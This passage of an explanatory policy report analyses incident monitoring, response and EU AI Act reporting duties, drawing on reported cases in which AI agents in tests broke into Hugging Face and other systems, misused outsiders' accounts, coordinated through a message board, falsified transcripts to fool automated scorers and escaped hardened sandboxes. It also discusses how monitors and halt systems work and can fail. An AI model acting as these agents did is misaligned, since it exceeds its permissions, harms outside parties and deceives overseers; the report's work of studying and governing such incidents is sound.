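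The agents also tried to falsify the records, and researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, mostly to fool the automated scorer. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two organisations may have examined different records. Either way, a company needs at least one log that its models can't write to.

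### How companies can use near misses

A near miss lets a company learn how a serious incident could happen before one does. It can also trigger a reassessment under the Code, so a signatory can't dismiss it just because nobody was hurt.

The failed escape on 8 May and the alert on 27 June would count as near misses in the ordinary sense. The events of 26 May probably went further, because agents in an unrelated run also used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. OpenAI has found no evidence that this misuse led to the July attack, but it shows that agents would already misuse outsiders' accounts in May.

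Each event looked fairly small by itself. If OpenAI had recorded the late-May observation in a register that on-call staff could search, the responders on 27 June would have known that this was the second sighting of the message board in about a month. They might still have let the run continue, but they would have had to explain why a known problem was spreading, which is harder than explaining a single odd event during a hacking test.

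METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, probably too many to investigate them all in depth.

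Companies can also use near misses to test their monitoring. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, with new monitoring in place. It caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the monitoring missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed cases, a model explored other machines for no good reason and tried unsuccessfully to access some that belonged to other employees. This looks similar to what OpenAI's agents were doing before July, and OpenAI could repeat the mistake of 27 June by rating such behaviour as low-severity.

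### What OpenAI changed in its incident response

Before July, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many of its largest training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the break-in. The company calculates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but after studying the incident OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, an advantage the monitors wouldn't have with a new kind of behaviour.

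An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if staff had responded as they did in June. The more important change is therefore to what happens after an alert. In August, OpenAI began adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The new procedure is meant to define:

- which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and how urgently;
- which security, safety and research teams must take part;
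- who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

The monitoring system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as those for a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the alert was genuine and the responders knew it, so under this rule they should have stopped the run. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and a tired engineer may still misjudge which ones qualify.

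OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. If the decision takes another 30 minutes, an agent could have about an hour before anyone stops it. On 19 July, agents read the stored secrets about two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a response within an hour would probably have prevented that.

### The two pauses and the central halt system

OpenAI has paused some of its most advanced work twice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environment and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities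 as its reasons.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. During a training task that involved searching, an agent gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

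Detection had improved greatly since May, but staff were still slow to stop the incident. If the alert was in the most severe category, they took about five times the 30 minutes allowed. OpenAI's account does not make clear whether they spent that time deciding or trying to switch things off.

Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, is a central system for tracking and stopping research work. It can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop producing output. This is sensible, because otherwise an agent could escape control by disabling Control Room.

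The remaining 35 seconds come from the way servers temporarily store permission to run a model. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay, though it hardly matters compared with two and a half hours. People will now account for most of the total delay unless the company lets software give the order. OpenAI has begun to do that for one kind of event, automatically stopping the work when its monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet.

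### Monitoring of models in internal use

OpenAI now monitors everything its frontier models do in research and in its staff's everyday work. As the company described the system in August, the first layer was a set of classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. People see only the cases that remain after this filtering.

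When OpenAI staff use a model in everyday work, the monitors look especially for attempts to take data out of the company or send confidential information to the wrong place. Employees who use the coding tool Codex must generally turn on Auto-Review, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen. This reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on records from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also investigates every safeguard failure, even harmless ones, and searches for misbehaviour without waiting for an employee to report it.

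Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes monitoring by "hierarchical summarization", according to a LessWrong reader. Models summarize long records of agents' work in stages, so a person can review far more activity than anyone could read in full.

The same reader worries about the employee who handles the alerts at the end of this process, which may come from hundreds or thousands of agents. Each transcript could look innocent even though the agents are coordinating, and a model that summarises transcripts might describe another model's behaviour too favourably. METR's experience with its own AI analysts suggests this concern is realistic. Companies could reduce the problem by having a different developer's model write some of the summaries and by regularly giving staff raw transcripts to compare with them.

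### How long companies took in other cases

Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

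In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not find out until September.

The table compares these cases with the others at OpenAI. A dash marks an unknown date or delay.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the company | Notice to those affected or to government | Publication | Delay from the start of the event |
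|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a shared service inside OpenAI | 26 June to 5 July | First alert 27 June; takeover discovered 5 July | 6 July, to the software's maker | By 26 August | 9 days to discovery, 10 to notice, up to 61 to publication |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 8 days to the alert, 9 to notice, 10 to OpenAI's announcement |
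| Australian Medicare portal | June | – | September | By November | About 2 to 4 months to notice |
| Anthropic's four incidents | – | – | – | 30 July to 9 September | – |
| OpenAI training agent contacts a chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | – | By 18 November | 15 minutes to discovery, up to 59 days to publication |

The Medicare case has the longest known delay before notice, although Australia's prime minister described its direct effects as minor. By the time of the notice, OpenAI was searching old training records for misbehaviour, which may be how it found the case. If so, good records eventually made the notice possible but did not replace monitoring at the time.

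The law did not necessarily require a company to report any of these events. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking.

### Security failure or alignment problem

The Hugging Face incident can be seen as an ordinary security failure in which the intruders were AI agents. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for one shared service, left the evaluations outside its chain-of-thought monitoring and ignored an alert. Any of these mistakes could have let in a human attacker. In the test, OpenAI also asked models to hack, removed their usual safeguards and gave them tasks that may have had no solution. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack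 infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

People who examined the attack also found little sign of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

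The other view is that a well-aligned model wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face even when it had the opportunity. Some agents recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on. One hesitated until another agent posted a go-ahead, then treated the message as permission. Others refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". So the agents had the information they needed to make the right decision, but many took part anyway.

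CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Anthropic also judged that its models' behaviour was misaligned in its four incidents. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt at concealment.

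The evidence favours the second view, in a limited form. The behaviour began in May with spreadsheets and missing files, and in September, after OpenAI had rebuilt its defences, an agent went online during a search task. The peculiar conditions of a hacking test therefore can't explain everything. Training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, and they did so in many settings. This doesn't show that the models had long-term plans of their own or wanted to escape human control, but an agent that will break into another company for a better test score is dangerous even without such plans or desires.

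The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it may not be enough when companies run so many agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

Better security is still the fastest way to limit the damage and would help whatever the cause, but OpenAI can't rely on containment alone. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI found these weaknesses through deliberate testing, which it will have to repeat with every more capable model.

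## Which events must be reported under EU law

A company can keep most of what it learns from an investigation to itself. Its duty to tell the AI Office depends on whether there has been a "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines this as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
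- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reproduces the full wording. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The threshold also differs between items. A week-long power cut is serious, but on a literal reading it isn't irreversible, because the electricity comes back. It would count only if it caused some other harm, such as a death. The item on fundamental rights contains no word like "serious", so a single discriminatory decision by a hiring tool could be enough.

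The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the definition in more detail, but it is for providers of high-risk AI systems, who have their own reporting duty under Article 73. For the duty in Article 55, the law firm Latham & Watkins refers companies to the Code instead, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. According to the consultancy RSM, the consultation on the draft closed on 7 November 2025 and a final version was still to come. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one since, and the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems has presumably made it less urgent.

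Both duties use the same definition, so the draft is still useful as an analogy. It would narrow the item on fundamental rights to significant and large-scale interference, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the significance and permanence of property damage matter.

Some companies could have both duties for the same event, for example if they build a high-risk product on their own model. Since the Digital Omnibus, some providers of such systems report directly to the AI Office instead of through the member states, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains.

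### A duty for models, a definition for systems

Article 55(1)(c), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" but sets no threshold of its own. The threshold therefore has to come from Article 3(49), which is about AI systems, while Article 55 applies to companies that provide models. According to Recital 97, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

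This usually makes little practical difference, because few people use a model on its own. An agent is a model plus the software that lets it use tools, so an agent that breaks into a company is an AI system on any sensible reading.

The system involved in an incident may belong to another company. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on a model made by Fennick, the invented company from the earlier examples, and the agent sends customers' savings to the wrong accounts. The bank runs the system, but Fennick may be the only one who can find out why the model behaved that way. Article 55 has no exception for systems that other companies built, and its broad phrase "relevant information about" suggests that Fennick should report what it knows.

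The mismatch matters most when something happens to a model that isn't running as part of any system, for example when someone copies its weights from storage.

### What the Code adds

The Code's list of events, in Measure 9.3, includes one that the Act's definition lacks.

| Event | Article 3(49) of the Act | Measure 9.3 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Yes | Yes |
| Serious harm to health | Yes | Yes, mental or physical |
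| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Yes | Yes |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | No | Yes |

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers access to the weights as well as their transfer, so opening the files without taking them could count as exfiltration by an intruder.

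But the Code's glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. The Act defines "serious incident", and signatories promise in Commitment 9 of the Code to report serious incidents. Lawyers can therefore read the extra item in two ways.

On the narrow reading, a signatory has to report a breach only if it also causes one of the harms in Article 3(49). The extra item would then affect only the reporting deadline, which is earlier for a breach that seriously damages property than for other damage to property.

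On the wide reading, signatories have promised to report every serious breach involving their model. The drafters listed exfiltration by name, although it will rarely cause a death or a blackout immediately. Under Recital 9, the Code should also be interpreted according to its purpose, with a focus on assessing and reducing systemic risk. Since the Code is voluntary, it can require more than the Act does.

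Although the narrow reading fits the glossary better, the AI Office will probably prefer the wide one, which fits the purpose of the Code better. A signatory loses little by following the wide reading, since under recital 10 a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission repeats that assurance alongside its reporting template. A company that hasn't signed the Code has a stronger argument for relying on the Act's definition alone.

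### How close the link to the harm must be

A model can lead to harm "indirectly", through other people's decisions. Latham & Watkins give an example from the draft guidance in which an AI system analyses a patient's data incorrectly and a doctor relies on the result. The provider would have to report the harm even though it occurs only after the doctor's decision. The Commission takes the same approach to a refused loan.

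Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must report if it establishes a causal link between its model and the harm or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". For example, malware might permanently disable a regional water supplier's control systems, and Fennick might find that its model wrote very similar code for an anonymous user the week before. Fennick can't prove that this user was the attacker, but the similarity is probably enough for a reasonable suspicion, so it should report. This applies even though the model did exactly what the user asked, because the Act's definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction.

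A suspected link between the model and the harm is enough to require a report. A company that isn't sure whether any harm happened doesn't clearly have to report, but it still has to keep track of the relevant information.

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how indirect the link between a model and a harm can be. If a poisoner had asked a chatbot for a fact in standard chemistry textbooks, few people would say that the chatbot led to the death. A sensible test would be whether the harm would have been much less likely without the model, but companies currently have to decide for themselves how indirect is too indirect.

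### Why near misses need no separate report

A serious incident requires actual harm, so the definition excludes near misses, however alarming. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, uses a wider definition that includes "near harm" events, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

Hennis (2026) observes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act doesn't mention near misses, and counts three measures in the Code that do: those on updating the Framework, updating the Model Report, and identifying risks. Measure 9.2 is a fourth, because it requires a serious incident report to include patterns that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on earlier near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss from another document, possibly months later.

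Not requiring reports of every near miss makes practical sense, because agents fail and misbehave so often that the reports could overwhelm a small office. But early warnings can be the most useful reports. OpenAI's responders saw agents moving through its research network two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company probably had no duty to tell the AI Office then.

### Whether the duty covers unreleased models

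Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such a model.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. According to a recital, the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Its definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception.

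Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption is decisive. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. The think tank cep reaches a similar conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal.

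On the other side, Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, which would make little sense if their duties began only at release. The Code's first recital expressly includes development before a model reaches the market, and Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The Commission repeated, in a statement to Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, its view that the duties cover a model's whole life.

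These arguments are strongest for a model that the company eventually sells. The company then clearly becomes the provider of a model on the EU market, and the reference to development extends its duties to the earlier stages. If the model never reaches the market, it's much less clear that the company was ever its provider in the Act's sense. The Code doesn't resolve this, because it uses "model" to mean a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so the Act's definition still applies, including its exception for research.

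The exemption also ends when a company puts a system into service, which under the Act includes using it in the EU for the company's own purposes. If OpenAI's staff in Dublin use an unreleased model for their everyday work, the Act may apply even though no customer has access to the model. It is harder to argue that the Act covers a model used only in tests.

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Article 2(8) gives this view some support because it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for planned, officially approved tests with human participants, according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, and nobody planned or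 approved the attack on Hugging Face. MLex (2026) also describes the treatment of escapes as unclear and reports that lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether the Act needs an update.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. The Act is product legislation, and its central concepts assume that a company has chosen to supply something. For comparison, Gori cites the Product Liability Directive, which gives manufacturers a possible defence if they never meant a product to leave their control. For AI, Gori asks whether a company need only say that it didn't want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

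Only the EU courts can settle the question, but Scannell is probably right about tests that stay inside the laboratory. Breaking into another company's servers is hard to regard as still being "testing activity", so the Commission's position seems more persuasive there, though it relies more on the exemption's purpose than on its wording. A strict exemption would also, perversely, give companies the weakest reporting duties for models that may be their most capable and have the fewest safeguards.

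### The Hugging Face break-in

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, according to a Euractiv article about a different incident, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Luck could affect whether an incident must be reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the research model. OpenAI already sells a version of Sol, so testing it isn't pre-market testing, and the exemption for such testing is a much weaker defence here. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards for the test, but this doesn't help its case much, because the Code treats versions with few or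 no safeguards as part of the same model.

Sol played a smaller part in the attack than the research model, but that can be enough to require a report if indirect contributions count. If OpenAI had run the test with the research model alone, Hugging Face could have suffered the same damage, but the duty to report would have depended entirely on the dispute over unreleased models.

The next test is harm. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. Even if it were, the disruption doesn't seem to have been irreversible.

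A breach of fundamental rights is possible if the agents accessed personal data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the duty to report a personal data breach applies even without a human attacker. But a data breach doesn't necessarily mean that someone broke the law. The agents also obtained only limited internal data, so the incident probably falls short of the large-scale interference described in the draft guidance.

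The best argument for requiring a report under the Act is harm to property. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and copied private code. It is debatable whether copying data harms property, since the owner still has the original. But repairing compromised servers and replacing stolen credentials costs money, and the damage could be serious even if it wasn't permanent.

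Under the wide reading of the Code, the duty to report is much less disputable, because this was plainly a serious cyberattack. The incident was also linked to the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates globally and that the incident affected customers in the EU. As a signatory, OpenAI was therefore right to report it. A company that hadn't signed the Code would have had a respectable argument for not reporting it.

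### The RubyGems incident

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download software packages. In September 2026, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claims about the flaw.

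According to Euractiv, the Commission's spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Soares writes that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required, but the spokesperson's reported remarks are less conclusive. Whether OpenAI had to file a report depends on what the agents did.

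- If OpenAI's account is right, there was no harm and no serious incident.
- If the agents tried to exploit the flaw and failed, this was at most a near miss, and OpenAI owed no separate report.
- If they succeeded, the case for reporting would be much stronger. An attacker who can alter packages in a registry can reach everyone who installs them, so even a short intrusion could be a serious cybersecurity breach.

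The agents may also have run only on an unreleased model, which would raise the dispute over testing again.

On the public evidence, OpenAI doesn't clearly appear to have broken the rule. But OpenAI holds most of the records that could show whether the agents got in, so outsiders have to rely heavily on the company's own account. Measure 9.1 of the Code also requires signatories to review outside sources, including media reports, social media posts and research papers, so OpenAI couldn't reasonably ignore the researchers' findings once they were published.

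OpenAI's other decisions don't clearly show which incidents it thinks it must report. In the spring, its agents used a dormant German-language wiki as an improvised discussion board. Euractiv says OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, and infers from the company's choices that it may interpret the duty fairly narrowly. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission says that OpenAI did file a report. Hennis gives the same account and names Thomas Regnier as the Commission spokesperson who confirmed it.

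If Hennis and The Next Web are right, OpenAI reported an event that probably wasn't a serious incident. The agents stole nothing, and Hennis finds no harm that fits Article 3(49). OpenAI may have reported it out of caution while its disclosure practices were under scrutiny. That wouldn't explain its silence about RubyGems, but it may have believed nothing harmful had happened there.

### Stolen weights without further harm

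Suppose a hacker copies the weights of Fennick's released model from a storage server. The hacker doesn't damage the server or take any personal data, and so far nobody has used the stolen copy.

Under the Act alone, Fennick probably doesn't have to report the theft. Weights in storage aren't an AI system, so it's doubtful that there has been an incident "of an AI system". The theft could have seriously harmed Fennick's property, since the weights may have cost hundreds of millions of euros to produce and a competitor could now use them for free, and the definition doesn't exclude harm to the provider's own property. But the hacker, not the model, caused that harm. Article 55 separately requires Fennick to protect its model with adequate cybersecurity. The theft may be evidence that it failed to, but that duty doesn't include a duty to report.

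The answer changes somewhat if the model copies itself off Fennick's servers. An agent with access to those servers is part of a running system, and its own behaviour leads to the loss. Fennick would then only have to decide whether the loss counts as serious harm to property.

As a signatory, Fennick should report in both cases. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers theft by an "unauthorised actor" as well as by the model itself, so the drafters evidently meant to include such events. Fennick should report even though its lawyers could make a serious argument that the Act's definition prevails and that none of its four harms has happened yet. As with a downloadable model, Fennick can neither see what people do with the copy nor take it back. If it waits until someone uses the stolen model in an attack, its report will come too late for the AI Office to warn anyone.

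## What an EU incident report contains and when it is due

Measures 9.1 to 9.4 of the Code set out what a signatory must find out about a serious incident, what it must tell the AI Office and how quickly. For providers that haven't signed, the only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay", though the AI Office will probably compare their reporting times with the Code's timetable.

### Where a company has to look

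Harm often begins after a provider's own logs end, so a company may first learn from a newspaper that someone died after following its chatbot's medical advice. Measure 9.1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, therefore requires signatories to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also consider the Code's example methods for monitoring released models.

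Signatories must also tell others, including users and businesses that modify the model or build on it, about direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities, "if available". Because of that qualifier, the Code doesn't clearly oblige a company to create a channel. It also doesn't specify how often a company must check the outside sources, although searching the news only once a quarter would fit badly with deadlines counted in days.

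### The nine items of information

Suppose a criminal uses a stolen API key to run Fennick's model as an agent, and the agent breaks into Halden, an invented courier company. Halden notices on 27 February, and its investigators send Fennick a list of suspicious internet addresses. On 3 March, Fennick finds the same addresses in its logs.

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that Fennick must track, document and report. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the last two can come later.

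| Item | Fennick's entry | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 24 to 27 February | Initial |
| 2. Harm and victims | Halden's parcel tracking failed for a day; the attacker copied 40,000 customers' records | Initial |
| 3. Chain of events | Stolen key, then an unpatched server, then an administrator's password | Initial |
| 4. Model involved | The model released in July, running inside a free planning program | Initial |
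| 5. Evidence of the model's involvement | Logs of 212 sessions that match Halden's server records | Initial |
| 6. The company's response | Cancelled the key and told Halden on 3 March; is testing a new filter | Initial |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other providers about the planning program | Initial |
| 8. Root cause, including inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | The filter judged each request separately, so it missed an attack split into harmless-looking steps | Second update |
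| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | Two similar attempts failed in January | First update |

Fennick has to report only what it knows, but it must record what information is missing. act legal stresses that the duty doesn't require a company to know immediately what can't yet be known. The level of detail required also depends on how severe the incident is.

Letting companies report the root cause later makes sense. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in more than five weeks after it discovered its own involvement. A company that had to explain the cause within days would probably guess, and might then feel committed to its guess.

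The eighth item is also the most sensitive, because it covers the inputs that produced the harmful behaviour and how they got past the safeguards. A good answer comes close to instructions for repeating the attack. Fennick can redact information only as far as other EU law requires.

### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets a different deadline for each type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
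|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company gets twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, even though a death is more serious than most breaches. The drafters presumably considered urgency, since an attack can spread while the company is still writing its report, and the cause of a death may take longer to establish.

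The Code counts "days" here but "business days" elsewhere, so weekends presumably count. A company that learns of a power-grid failure on a Friday may have to report it by Sunday. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define. It also doesn't specify which deadline applies when an event fits several rows, but the shortest is the safe choice. If similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the company may add them to the first incident's report, as long as it meets the first incident's deadline.

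### When the clock starts

Each deadline runs from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. Fennick's five days therefore begin on 3 March, although Halden has known about the break-in since 27 February. OpenAI found its link to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. That is two weeks after the agents first broke in and nine days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

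This rule is fair to a company that couldn't have known about an incident earlier. It also gives companies less reason to hide an old incident, because a report filed promptly after discovery isn't late. But the rule rewards companies that don't look for incidents. A provider that keeps poor logs or ignores messages from victims may never become aware of an incident. It would be breaking its duty to monitor, but that is much harder to prove than a missed deadline.

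The wording also leaves unclear when the reporting period starts. A signatory must report a link that it suspects "with reasonable likelihood", but the period runs from when it becomes "aware of the involvement". If awareness required proof, a company with only a strong suspicion would have to report but would have no deadline, so a reasonable suspicion should be enough to start the period.

The Code also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If an analyst at Fennick had matched most of the addresses on 1 March and told nobody, Fennick could claim that it became aware only when a manager found out. Accepting that claim would give companies more time to report if they escalate problems slowly.

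### Updates, the final report and retention

After the initial report, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must cover all nine items.

| Date | What happens in Fennick's case |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Fennick discovers its model's involvement |
| 8 March | Initial report due; Fennick files it that day |
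| 5 April | First update due |
| 3 May | Second update due |
| 20 May | Fennick resolves the incident |
| 19 July | Final report due |

Update deadlines run from the date of filing, so if Fennick had filed on 5 March, updates would have been due by 2 April and 30 April. On its actual schedule, a third update would have been due by 31 May if the incident had not been resolved on 20 May. Each update must include any further required information that is available, so if Fennick finds the root cause in April, it can't wait until July to report it.

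An incident counts as resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Cancelling the stolen key wouldn't be enough, because another criminal could split up an attack in the same way. OpenAI's repair of its shared service in early July wouldn't have been enough either.

The company itself decides, at least at first, whether an incident is resolved. It can end the updates by declaring the incident resolved too early, or delay the final report by leaving the incident open, since the Code doesn't limit how long an incident can stay open. Delaying is less attractive because the company must keep sending updates every four weeks.

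Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the documentation or of the incident, whichever is later. If an October log helps explain the February break-in, Fennick has to keep it for at least five years from February. Signatories must keep other records, such as descriptions of a model's architecture and safety tests, for at least ten years from the model's release.

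### The Commission's template

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* explains that the form's fields follow the information required under Commitment 9. The Commission wants the form to make reporting more consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Companies that haven't signed the Code can presumably use it too, since it is meant to help show compliance with Article 55 itself.

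act legal remarks that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the form has none. Fennick would send at least four reports about Halden, so the AI Office could easily mix them up unless Fennick labelled them itself.

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have such a field. It also has fields for the date the company detected the incident and the date it realised that it had to report it. A regulator could see from these dates how long the company took to decide, which would be just as useful for general-purpose models.

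### Other reports on the same event

A report to the AI Office doesn't replace reports under other EU laws. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes parallel reporting channels that require similar but not identical information, with different deadlines and templates. The main ones are under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) on network security, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance, and Article 73 of the AI Act.

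| Law | Who reports what | First deadline | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data report breaches, unless these are unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Further details in phases |
| NIS 2 | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and courier services, report significant incidents | Early warning within 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; final report a month after that notification |
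| DORA | Financial firms report major computer incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month after the latest intermediate one |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |

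Halden would probably have to send an early warning under NIS 2 by 28 February. Its fuller NIS 2 notification and its GDPR report would both be due by 2 March, a day before Fennick knew it was involved. Fennick may not have to report under either law, because the systems the agent broke into and the data it copied were Halden's. If Halden were a bank, DORA would require a first report within a day.

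Once the high-risk rules apply, they will partly avoid duplicate reporting. A&O Shearman explain that under the draft guidance, if financial or critical-infrastructure rules already require a report, an incident needs a second report under the AI Act only if it involves fundamental rights. Article 55 has no such exception. Latham & Watkins advise companies with duties under both the high-risk rules and Article 55 to align their processes where they can.

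### Why there is still no single reporting point

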